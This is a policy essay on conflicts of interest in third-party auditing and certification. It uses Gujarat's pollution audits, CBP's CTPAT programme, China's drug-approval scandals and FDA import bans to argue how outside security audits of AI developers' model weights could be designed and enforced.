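Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

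The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing them properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. They estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in their sample.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 to come under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

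- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
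- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Auditors who invented a reading apparently chose one that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

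The table covers all the pollutants in that last season. Its percentages come from adding up the researchers' estimates, so they are approximate.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

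Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at these plants than at the others. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

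The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues offer the convincing explanation that an accurate report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for plants just over the limit.

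### Which of the changes worked

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. Auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund, given nearly twice the usual fee and subject to the risk of a back-check. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a plant could still choose its auditor, for instance, paying from a central fund would not stop it from looking for a lenient one.

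There is some evidence on accuracy pay because it began a year after the new rules took effect. Reported pollution at plants under those rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. But this comparison was not randomised. The auditors also saw how the formula scored their first-year readings, so some may have become more careful because they now knew how closely they were being checked.

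The higher fee alone probably did little, because an auditor who expected no checks could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. With back-checks, though, auditors who invented readings risked losing a good fee.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Other industries could also respond differently. But the same conflict of interest appears in credit rating, a market more like AI in that it has a few large assessors and wealthy clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

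### CTPAT as promoter and police

Government inspectors aren't paid by the firms they inspect, but they can still have conflicts of interest. CBP, the US customs agency, recruits firms to CTPAT and persuades other countries to recognise the programme. It also decides whether members' security is good enough. Each member that fails makes the programme look worse, so CBP has some reason to inspect less strictly.

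GAO's 2008 audit found that CBP had no systematic way to check whether members acted on the recommendations its specialists made after a validation. CBP agreed to fix this, and wrote in the same reply that its fiscal 2009 efforts would focus on "strengthening the partnership with member companies". This is consistent with promotion crowding out enforcement, but GAO did not draw that conclusion, and ordinary bad management could explain the lapse just as well.

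The conflict is sharper when the regulator also takes money from the industry. China's Pharmaceutical Administration, founded in 1978, received financial support from the drug companies it regulated, and its main responsibility was to help them develop. *Antibiotic Stewardship in Retail Pharmacies and the Access-Excess Challenge in China* concludes that this affected its motivation to regulate them.

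### The trial of private validators

In May 2007, CBP began a voluntary trial of validation by private firms, which Congress had told it to test for a year. The Chinese government would not let CBP staff validate suppliers in China, so members that imported only from there could not reach the higher tiers of benefits. CBP approved 11 contractors and invited the 304 members that bought at least 75% of their imports from China to take part.

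By December, 14 of the 304 had expressed interest and one had gone through a validation. According to the Department of Homeland Security, members worried mainly about the cost, which the law required them to pay, and about sharing business data with a third party. The reward was also uncertain, because CBP would still decide whether a member moved up a tier. A member that ignored the trial kept its existing benefits.

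CBP barred contractors from having any direct or indirect control over the company they validated, but that company still paid them. If the trial had grown, the contractors could have faced much the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors, and CBP was poorly equipped to notice if they gave in. It had not given them the electronic form its own specialists used, and it had no standard procedure for reviewing their results. It did not plan to write one because so few members had taken part.

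The trial shows that firms may not volunteer for an outside audit, even when the alternative is no validation. Confidentiality would probably be a bigger obstacle for AI developers, because their auditors would need to see how they protect their most valuable secrets. The trial produced only one validation, so it can't show whether private validators would have been lenient.

### Zheng Xiaoyu and China's drug approvals

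Zheng Xiaoyu ran China's drug regulator from its creation in 1998 until June 2005. He had risen from technician to managing director of a state-owned drug factory. According to Yang (2013), in *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China*, he used money from friends in the industry to lobby for the top job at an earlier drug agency in the 1990s. At the new regulator he took personal charge of drug approvals. He later put two of his former secretaries in charge of the departments that approved drugs and medical devices.

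In May 2007, a court found Zheng guilty of taking 6.5 million yuan (about $850,000) in bribes and of failing to ensure that drugs were safe. BMJ's *In Brief* (2007) reported that he was executed on 10 July. Most of the money came through his wife and son, and eight companies benefited. PharmTech, a trade magazine, reported that six medicines approved under Zheng were fake and that one approved antibiotic was believed to have killed at least ten people.

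Zheng's agency had a safeguard similar to the random assignment used in Gujarat. For each new drug, officials were supposed to draw seven or eight reviewers at random from a pool of 591 experts. But the random draw could do little good, because officials were free to ignore an unfavourable opinion or ask someone else for a better one. The reviewers also saw only the company's paperwork, and some reportedly took bribes.

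Even without bribery, the agency could not have properly reviewed the existing drugs it certified when it replaced provincial drug standards with national ones. It certified 147,900 of them in three months, and the office responsible had fewer than 20 staff. Twenty people sharing the work evenly would each have had to pass about 114 drugs every working day.

Something similar happened with GMP certificates. About 1,000 firms obtained one between 1999 and 2002, when certification was mainly voluntary and the national agency handled it. Zheng then required every drug maker to be certified by July 2004. When firms and local governments protested, he kept the deadline but let the provinces issue the certificates. Within a year the provinces had certified nearly 5,000 firms. Provincial officials wanted local factories to stay open, and many looked more at new equipment than at how a factory was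 run. Some firms filled in months' worth of forms with invented data.

Most of the bribes Zheng took were for drug approvals, so his arrest did not remove the provinces' reasons for passing local factories. The agency cancelled 157 GMP certificates during a drive in 2006 and 2007, less than 3% of the roughly 6,000 issued by the deadline. Most certified factories may have been sound, or inspectors may still have been reluctant to close the ones that weren't.

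The damage to drug approvals was easier to see. An official at the agency said about 150,000 existing approvals, most of the country's total, lacked adequate data. Yang concluded that the public had good reason not to trust most medicines from Chinese manufacturers. Companies withdrew 6,441 applications in the first half of 2007, about 22% of the total, apparently because they feared that stricter reviewers would reject them. *From Command-Control to Lifecycle Regulation*, a later review of Chinese drug law, attributes a severe loss of public trust to a series of scandals from 2006 to 2018. Zheng's case was only one cause of that loss, but it made even honest manufacturers' approvals weak evidence of their drugs' quality.

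People in the industry had tried to report fraud. Gao Chun, a pharmaceutical researcher, went to the regulator and its predecessor 35 times between 1995 and 2003 to do so. The Communist Party's anti-corruption official at the agency had been ineffective, and the agency treated him as one of its own. In 2006 the party replaced him with an outsider who answered mainly to its discipline commission, and she reportedly played a significant part in the case against Zheng.

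The prospect of work after retirement can influence officials even without a bribe. Yang describes retired officials who set up agencies to help companies obtain approvals. An official who hopes to do the same has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but that motive is much harder to prove than a payment.

### Expertise and cooperation

A defender of closer ties could reply that the people who understand an industry best usually work in it, and that firms tell a friendly inspector more than a hostile one. An overseer that refused to hire anyone from the industry might have independent staff who don't understand what they are inspecting.

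CTPAT provides some evidence in favor of cooperation. CBP argued that the partnership had improved security in places where the agency had no legal power. In a 2007 University of Virginia survey, more than half of the non-importers that responded had joined because their business partners required it. Only 29% of members answered, so the figure may not represent the rest, but it suggests that a voluntary scheme can reach firms that an inspector could not.

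CBP did not make full use of its access to member firms. It considered direct testing of members' security impractical. Its specialists could instead ask for the results of members' own audits and inspections, but CBP did not require specialists to consider those results until GAO recommended it.

Gujarat is better evidence on expertise, because the same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the client chose and paid them. The state did not have to replace experienced auditors with outsiders who knew less. But Duflo and colleagues accepted that expertise can limit how often auditors should change, and they suggested assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

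AI developers also stress the value of insiders' knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal safety work, not a replacement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a team inside the company could check its handling of catastrophic risks. Such a team could notice a problem long before a visiting auditor, but the developer would still pay its members. An outside auditor should therefore read the team's work and interview its members, but not treat their conclusions as independent.

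### Few clients and few auditors in AI

AI auditors would depend on each client more than auditors in Gujarat did. An audit team there could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An AI auditor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors under a White House accord, and those auditors could face pressure from the start to keep each client.

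Developers can also control what an auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information, and that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries. Altiorem's summary of the paper notes that most assessments now rely on public information or on limited access that developers control by contract. A developer could punish a critical auditor by giving it less access next time, even if someone else paid for the audit.

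Reputation may matter more in a small market, but that may not be enough to keep auditors strict. If there were only three respected auditors, a missed flaw that led to a theft could ruin one of them. But thefts of weights are rare and may go unnoticed, so a lenient auditor could keep its good name for years. Duflo and colleagues thought concentrated markets might encourage better audits, but said recent American experience showed that concentration was not enough without regulatory oversight.

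Staff already move between developers and the organisations that want to check them. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Moves like his bring knowledge that outsiders lack. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next year is more worrying, because a harsh report could ruin their chances of being hired. A ban on ever working for a developer would drive away many of the best candidates. A cooling-off period of a year or two would deter fewer of them, especially if the overseer paid auditors during it.

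Governments also have a conflict of interest because they are customers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the same handful of frontier models is becoming more important for national security work. A defence ministry has good reason to want those models' weights well protected, but it also has a reason to overlook a failed audit if suspending the certificate would interrupt its operations. The office that certifies developers should therefore be separate from the offices that buy from them, and should not need those offices' permission to publish a bad result.

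### What could carry over from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. Developers could pay a fixed levy to the overseer, which would hire the auditors and pay them a set fee whatever they found. The fee would have to be enough for auditors to make a serious attempt to steal the weights, or they would have the same reason to cut corners as those in Gujarat. Auditors would also have to be barred from selling other services to the developers they audit, since a consulting contract could give developers the influence they used to have through the audit fee.

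Random assignment would be weaker with so few auditors. If only three teams are qualified and one has recently worked for the developer, only two are left to assign, and the developer can cultivate good relations with both. Assignment would still stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. Each team could stay for two or three years, long enough to learn the developer's systems, and then move on. China's regulator adopted a similar rule after Zheng's fall, stationing about 1,300 inspectors at higher-risk drug factories and planning to rotate them every two years.

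Back-checks need a different design when there are only a few developers. If five developers were each audited once a year, repeating 20% of audits would mean repeating only one. Instead, the overseer could send a second team to repeat a random 20% of the checks within every audit. If an auditor had falsified ten of the 200 checks in an audit, repeating a random 40 of the 200 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the false ones.

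Back-checks work best for facts that a second team can confirm, such as who could open the weights on a given day. The second team would have to work quickly or use records that nobody can alter. Back-checks are less useful for judgements. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a state hacking group could break in, so a mismatch would not prove that either had biased its report.

The overseer could also pay auditors for accuracy. Auditors in Gujarat earned more when their pollution readings matched the back-checks, not when they reported more pollution. If an auditor of an AI developer were paid for each flaw it found, it would have a reason to fill its report with trivial ones. The overseer could instead base part of the fee on how well the auditor's findings matched the second team's, and part on how many serious planted flaws the auditor reported.

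Under some proposals, governments would license private verifiers that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would be choosing their own auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer has a strong reason to check a developer's security because its own money is at risk. But it pays only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the developer, which may never happen after a quiet theft of weights.

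Even honest audits will change little if nobody acts on them. The plants in Gujarat cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to shut them down. Similarly, an AI developer that expected no penalty for a bad report would have little reason to fix the problems the auditor found.

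## Suspending and withdrawing a certificate

A certifier's most severe penalty is to suspend or withdraw the certificate. Firms have reason to fear that penalty only if the certifier can notice a breach, investigate it, decide on a response and carry it out. Because a failure at any step prevents the penalty, a certifier that completed each of the four steps 70% of the time would penalize only about one breach in four.

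Outsiders also depend on withdrawal. If firms keep their certificates however badly they behave, holding one is no evidence of good security.

### How CBP responds to violations by CTPAT members

CBP finds members' violations mainly by reviewing seizure records daily, but the log it keeps often lacks the detail needed for the next steps. When GAO reviewed the log, 39% of the entries did not describe what officers had seized, which makes it harder to judge how serious an incident was.

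CBP's guidance requires a post-incident analysis of every incident. Staff are supposed to gather documents from the member, visit it if necessary, work out which firm was to blame and choose a penalty. They carried out 35 analyses for about 2,200 incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

Officials told GAO that the guidance was outdated. In practice, staff first asked the member for information and did a full analysis only if the programme's leaders ordered one. Fully investigating every small trademark seizure would waste time, but 2,200 incidents over five years is only about three a year for each of CTPAT's 157 staff. GAO also checked the files of five randomly chosen members and found eight incidents where staff had written that they would not investigate but had given no reason.

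The law allows CBP to suspend or remove a member that fails to meet its requirements, but does not require it to. GAO counted 166 suspensions and removals among the 480 members involved in incidents, or 35%. This count is probably too high, because CBP seems to have recorded the same suspension more than once in 30 cases. Subtracting one record for each case leaves 136, or 28%.

Even 136 penalties is about four times the number of analyses, so CBP seems to have punished many firms without investigating, as it should have, whether they were at fault.

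CBP may have forgiven first offences and punished repeat ones. GAO did not report whether the punished firms were repeat offenders, and one case it described does not fit that explanation.

### An air carrier with 117 incidents

In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in an incident involving an air carrier that belonged to CTPAT. Staff recorded that they would not analyse the incident, and the carrier kept its membership. It was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated the carrier in April 2024, and another incident occurred the same day. By the end of that September, the carrier had been involved in 76 incidents since its reinstatement. GAO found no sign that CBP had taken further action.

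These numbers may overstate how much the carrier's security worsened. CBP began recording more kinds of violation around that time, and recorded incidents for all member air carriers rose from 99 in fiscal 2023 to 428 in 2024. Some or all of the contraband may also have been the fault of customers whose cargo the airline carried. A post-incident analysis is meant to determine this, but CBP had declined to do one in 2021.

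CBP officials told GAO that they try to help members fix security problems before punishing them, and that they decide each case individually. Helping first makes sense because a firm that CBP removes no longer has to meet the programme's criteria, and CBP loses its access to the firm's sites. Members may also be more willing to report their own problems if they expect help.

Giving a firm time to make repairs works only if the certifier checks that they were made and penalizes the firm if they weren't. CBP had no written criteria or recorded reasons, so its supervisors could not tell whether staff were giving the air carrier time to improve or had forgotten about it. GAO recommended that CBP adopt criteria and document its decisions, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed.

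### What happens when a drug factory fails

The FDA has stronger powers over drug makers and uses them more visibly. After a bad inspection, it can send the company a warning letter listing the violations. It can also ban a foreign factory's drugs by placing the factory on an import alert, a public list that lets border staff detain shipments without examining them.

To get off the list, the company must show that it has fixed the problems, even if FDA has not proved that any particular shipment is bad. If FDA has also sent a warning letter, it will generally inspect the factory before removing the company from the list (*Import Alert 66-40*, 2026).

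FDA can still be slow to act. In April 2022, its investigators made an unannounced visit to a large Sun Pharma factory in Halol, India. They found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs, according to the news organisation ProPublica. FDA banned the factory's drugs that December, seven months after the inspection ended. ProPublica reported that the agency had waited eight years to impose the ban and declined to discuss why.

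The ban did not bring the factory up to standard quickly. The FDA inspected it again in June 2025 and gave it another "official action indicated", the worst outcome, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Not a good week for India’s Sun Pharma and API manufacturer Hikal* (2025). The factory was still on the list a year later.

### Exemptions for drugs in short supply

The ban on the Halol factory exempted 14 drugs that FDA considered medically necessary and at risk of shortage, including treatments for cancer and epilepsy (FDA, 2022). In its letter to Sun Pharma, the agency recommended that an independent third party review the production records and certify every lot of these drugs, and that each lot be tested three times. If a test gave an unexpected result, the third party would have to review the company's investigation before the lot could leave the factory.

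ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the exemptions FDA gave to more than 20 foreign factories over about 12 years covered at least 150 drugs or ingredients. FDA did not announce them, and Congress first learned of them from a footnote in 2024.

The table combines ProPublica's counts with FDA's letter and its import list.

| Factories | Drugs exempted at the time of the ban | June 2025 | June 2026 |
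|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Pharma, Halol (banned December 2022) | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Intas, two factories (banned June and November 2023) | More than 50 | 24 | 12 |

The FDA removes an exemption once it no longer fears a shortage, so the decline suggests that the country became less dependent on these factories, though that took years.

Janet Woodcock, who led FDA's drug centre for much of this period, called the exemptions a practical approach. She said that without them the agency might have had to turn to a completely unknown manufacturer. A former official involved in the decisions thought the extra checks made the chance of a bad drug tiny. For a cancer patient, a small risk of a faulty dose may well be better than no treatment.

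Whether FDA made the right choice depends on how often the exempted drugs were defective, but FDA did not routinely test them. Woodcock acknowledged that regular testing would have increased confidence but said it was expensive. FDA relied instead on consultants hired by the companies, although it had stopped trusting some of those companies partly because their test results were unreliable. The same arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

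ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from the Sun factory and the two Intas factories. The complaints described about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused any of them. Without a comparison with the same drugs from other factories, we can't tell from these complaints whether the exemptions did harm.

FDA has much better data on shortages. FDA's *Drug Shortages CY 2025* counts four new shortages in 2025, down from a peak of 251 in 2011. The agency's enforcement staff routinely consult its shortage specialists when deciding how to handle a failing factory. FDA has a clear measure of the harm a ban might cause but a poor one of the harm from an exemption, which makes exemptions easier to justify.

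The FDA had also helped make these companies hard to ban. Peter Baker, a former FDA inspector, said of such manufacturers, "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." ProPublica counted more than 250 approvals for Sun's generic drugs since the late 2000s, when Sun's violations began to accumulate. Woodcock said the agency feared companies would sue if it refused to approve new drugs because of past behaviour.

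Exempting individual drugs is still better than lifting a whole ban. USP, which sets standards for medicines, examined another banned site, in Ahmedabad, that made 94 drug products. Only 26 had more than 15% of the American market, so the FDA could block most of the others with less risk of a shortage.

### Why suspending an AI developer is harder

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so an overseer would have to penalise weaknesses that inspectors find before a theft, whereas CTPAT waits for a seizure. These penalties are harder to defend politically, because the developer can point out that nothing has been stolen.

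Suspension would not protect the remaining weights either. An import ban keeps a bad factory's drugs away from patients, but a suspended AI developer would still keep the weights on the same poorly protected servers. If the scheme is voluntary, the developer might also leave it and shut the inspectors out. To reduce the danger, the overseer would need the power to order changes to the system, such as removing the weights from a vulnerable data centre.

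A more valuable certificate would be harder to withdraw. If a government bought AI only from certified developers, developers would have a strong reason to seek certification, but a suspension could cut off hospitals, banks and the government's own security agencies. Officials would face the same choice as the FDA, with fewer alternative suppliers.

Governments can act against a developer they use, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. But officials may be less willing to punish a company they like over a worrying audit than to punish one they are angry with.

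A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if the overseer is more likely to impose it. Suppose suspension would cost a developer $2 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the overseer would impose it. The expected cost is $20 million. A $50 million fine with an 80% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $40 million and doesn't interrupt anyone's service.

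### Penalties an overseer could use

Mitch and colleagues outline a government-run scheme for AI security that includes repair plans, graduated penalties, suspension and public disclosure. Their industry-led scheme has all of these except graduated penalties. Without such penalties, an overseer might tolerate a developer that kept missing its repair deadlines, because the next step would be too drastic.

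A more usable scale could begin with penalties that leave customers unaffected:

| Finding | Penalty | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer misses a repair deadline | Public notice and a daily fine | All services |
| Two tests in a row find the same weakness | Monthly unannounced tests at the developer's expense | All services |
| One site has a serious weakness | Removal of the weights from that site until it passes a new test | Services run from other sites |
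| Several sites have serious weaknesses, or the developer falsified records | Suspended certificate; no new models, sites or government contracts | Existing services, with outside monitors on site |
| An attacker is exploiting a weakness | Immediate isolation of the affected systems | Essential services, from a secure site |

The freeze on new models, sites and contracts would stop a government from becoming more dependent on a failing developer, which FDA did not do with Sun. It would also hurt the developer, because a few months' delay matters a great deal in a competitive market. But it would do little to protect the weights the developer already has, so the overseer would have to order repairs at the same time.

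The scale should apply automatically unless a named official signs a published explanation. CBP's staff could let an incident pass without writing anything, whereas this official would have to justify leniency in public. Some details of a weakness would have to stay secret until the developer fixed it, but the overseer could still publish the penalty and the deadline.

Automatic penalties could discourage developers from reporting their own mistakes, and an overseer needs those reports because it will miss many lapses. A developer that promptly reports a weakness and repairs it on time could escape a fine, while one that hides the same weakness would move up to the next penalty. The overseer should order urgent protective measures in either case, because the weights remain exposed until the weakness is repaired.

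Some exemptions will be unavoidable. The overseer could list essential services before any crisis, publish the reason for each exemption, and set an expiry date for it. It should choose and pay the outside monitors, and test the exempted systems itself. The FDA had good reasons to keep some drugs available, but fewer for not publicizing the exemptions or for leaving the testing to the companies.

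A suspended developer should get its certificate back only after an outside team has attacked the repaired system and failed to reach the weights. Neither a promise to improve nor a six-month wait would be enough.

Governments can make the threat of suspension more credible by reducing their dependence on any one developer. An agency could keep a second certified model ready for its most important work and practise switching to it once a year. This would cost money, and the second model might be worse at some tasks. But once officials had practised the switch successfully, they would find it easier to suspend the first developer, which would then have more reason to take the threat seriously.

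## What a passed audit and a record without known thefts can prove

When an outside team attacks a developer's systems and fails to reach the weights, the systems may be secure or the team may have missed a way in. A passed audit leaves the same doubt. The amount of doubt depends on how often insecure firms pass and how many firms were insecure to begin with.

### What a pass is worth

In this invented example, 50 of 100 firms meet the standard. An audit passes 95% of those firms and 40% of the rest, so on average it certifies 47.5 firms that meet the standard and 20 that don't. A certified firm then has about a 70% chance of meeting the standard. If a stricter audit still passes 95% of the firms that meet the standard but only 10% of the rest, that chance rises to about 90%.

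The result also depends on how common sound firms are before anyone audits them. The table keeps the 95% pass rate for sound firms.

| Firms that are sound before the audit | Chance that a certified firm is sound, if 40% of unsound firms pass | Same chance, if 10% of unsound firms pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

The top row is the main concern for the higher security levels, which few developers may meet. If only a fifth of firms are sound and the audit is lenient, most certified firms are unsound. Failing a lenient audit is much stronger evidence that a firm is unsound than passing is that it is sound. If half the firms are sound, 92% of those that fail the lenient audit are unsound.

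The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that 40% and 10% are plausible. If the auditors there correctly passed every reading within the legal limit, they also passed about 65% of the readings over it under the old rules, and about 14% under the new ones. The chance that a passing reading was actually within the limit was at best 66% under the old rules and 92% under the new ones. These figures are rough because the back-checkers measured pollution on different days from the auditors.

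Nobody has measured how often an insecure AI developer would pass an audit. Planting flaws for auditors to find would give an estimate. A second audit would also help, but it would add nothing if both auditors overlooked the same things. In the lenient example, passing two independent audits raises the chance that the developer is sound from 70% to 85%.

### What a clean record is worth

There are so few frontier developers that even a record without known thefts is weak evidence of security. Such a record therefore gives little support to a developer who argues that results matter more than audits.

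The calculation uses three quantities: the yearly rate of thefts per company (r), the number of company-years on record (n), and the chance that outsiders learn of a theft (d). The expected number of known thefts is r × n × d. If thefts occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of no known thefts is e^(−r × n × d), which falls to 5% when r × n × d is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/(n × d), because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a record without known thefts.

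Suppose, again as an invented example, that six companies each go five years without a known theft, for a total of 30 company-years. The upper limit on the theft rate is then 10% per company per year if outsiders learn of every theft, and 20% if they learn of half. The true rate could be close to zero, but the record can't rule out that each company loses its weights once a decade on average.

To show that the annual theft rate per company is below 1%, the companies would need about 300 company-years without a known theft, which would take six of them 50 years. If half of all thefts stayed hidden, it would take them 100 years.

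These limits rest on four assumptions:

- Every company has the same rate. In reality, an average of 10% could come from five companies that are never robbed and one with a rate of 60%.
- Thefts are independent. A flaw in a supplier that several developers share could expose all of them at once.
- The chance of learning about a theft is known. Outsiders hear of one only if the company notices it and the news gets out. If each happens 70% of the time, d is 49%. It is lower for recent thefts, which have had less time to surface.
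- The rate stays constant.

The record may not be free of thefts either. RAND pointed to one leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. Counting one known theft in the 30 company-years would raise the upper limit from 10% to about 16%.

Showing that certification prevents thefts would be even harder. If three of the six companies were certified, and certification halved each one's yearly rate of theft from 4% to 2%, there would still be a 41% chance that neither group suffered a theft in five years. The record would then contain no evidence that certification had helped.

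### Attackers who adapt

A constant rate is the least plausible of the four assumptions, because thieves choose their targets and learn from failure. A thief who learns what auditors check can look for weaknesses they don't check. The past rate of theft also depended on the tools and defences of the time. If only the last two of the five years resemble the present, the six companies have only 12 relevant company-years between them, and the upper limit rises to 25% even if outsiders learn of every theft.

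Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, showed how attackers can defeat a screening system by adapting to it, even if it works well against everyone else. They studied an American programme that gave airline passengers a secret risk score and flagged the highest scorers for closer searches. Passengers could tell when staff singled them out. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless trips to find out which of them the system didn't flag, and choose one of those for an attack.

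Their example assumes that an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers closely, that a close search catches 75% of armed attackers, and that the basic check everyone else goes through catches 25%. If staff choose passengers at random, they catch 29% of attackers. If they use the score to choose 6% of passengers and pick the other 2% at random, an attacker whom the score never selects can get a close search only through the random picks, and staff catch 26% of such attackers.

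Three percentage points is a small loss, and the score would beat random choice against attackers who hadn't tested it. The airport's total also depends heavily on the basic check. Raising that check's success rate from 25% to 40% would lift the total under random selection from 29% to 43%.

A public certificate resembles a risk score that attackers can read. If an overseer tests certified developers less often, thieves can use the certificates to predict which developers will face fewer tests.

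Smugglers already exploit trusted status at the Mexican border. KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border* reported that they were hiding drugs on the cars of vetted travellers, who unknowingly carried them across. In a Texas case covered by KUT, a public radio station, an FBI affidavit said a gang had chosen its targets by watching the fast lane for such travellers. The vetting of these drivers could have been accurate, and their good standing made them useful to smugglers. Crime experts told inewsource (2023), a news organisation in San Diego, that smugglers target only a small fraction of the people who cross, but it is almost impossible to know how many.

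Trucks have a similar lane. Judicial Watch, a campaign group, quoted a government inspector general's finding that the lane's benefits "make the program attractive to drug smugglers".

### Models of attackers who seek out trusted firms

Several researchers have built this behaviour into models of trusted-trader and trusted-traveller schemes. Their models differ on how much an attacker gains from a trusted firm or person, partly because they make different assumptions about the vetting. *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* called CTPAT an honour system and assumed it had only a 20% chance of detecting someone who infiltrated a certified shipper's container.

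Bakshi and Gans (2010), in *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, were more optimistic. In their model of CTPAT, customs first sets its inspections and audits, firms then decide whether to join, and terrorists pick the container with the best odds of getting through. Customs does best when it spreads its inspections so that no container is an especially attractive target. Firms that join still get fewer inspections, but only because their better security has made their containers less risky. On these assumptions, the programme lowers the expected cost of a disaster without raising costs for traders.

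The model also implies that members will neglect their security unless customs audits them. To deter this, customs has to audit a share of members each year equal to 1/(1 + k), where k is roughly the penalty for failing divided by the benefit of cheating. If the penalty equals the benefit, customs has to audit half the members every year. If the penalty is three times the benefit, a quarter is enough. CBP planned at the time to revalidate each member every three years, which would be enough only if the penalty were at least twice the benefit. Real audits would have to be more frequent, because the formula assumes that an audit always detects cheating.

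*Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership* (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş, 2022) models an attacker who sees how much each firm has invested in security before choosing a target. In this model, customs could safely stop inspecting members altogether only for those with defences strong enough to keep attackers away.

Attackers can also apply for trusted status. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) models an airport that catches 80 of every 100 attackers. The airport then offers lighter screening to travellers who pass a background check and spends the staff time it saves on screening everyone else. The check rejects 70% of attackers and wrongly rejects 20% of innocent people. The results below assume that half of all travellers apply and that the airport sets the lighter screening at the best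 level.

| Attackers who apply for trusted status | Attackers who get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| A quarter | 13.3 |
| Half | 16.7 |
| All | 19.6 |

The programme helps even when many attackers apply, but the benefit shrinks to almost nothing if they all do. If only 10% of travellers apply, the programme saves so little staff time that the benefit disappears once a quarter of attackers apply. Better vetting makes a large difference. With a check that rejects 90% of attackers, only 13.3 get through even if all of them apply.

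An AI developer faces the same problem when it decides whom to trust with its weights. An intelligence service could have an agent apply for a job with access to them. Most applicants would be honest, so the vetting would look successful nearly all the time, even if it missed the agent.

### Random checks and deterrence

One reply is to make some checks random, so that an attacker can't learn in advance how to avoid them. Jackson and colleagues suggested randomly varying how much trusted travellers are screened, which might allow less screening on average. An overseer of AI developers could likewise choose some of the sites for its attack tests at random. If it could test two of a developer's ten sites each year and always chose the two it thought riskiest, a thief could concentrate on the other eight. If it tested the riskiest site and drew the second at random, each of the other nine would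 have only an 11% chance of a test, but none would be exempt.

Random selection is useless if the check itself doesn't work. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) points out that if a close search finds no more than a basic one, it doesn't matter which passengers staff select for the close search.

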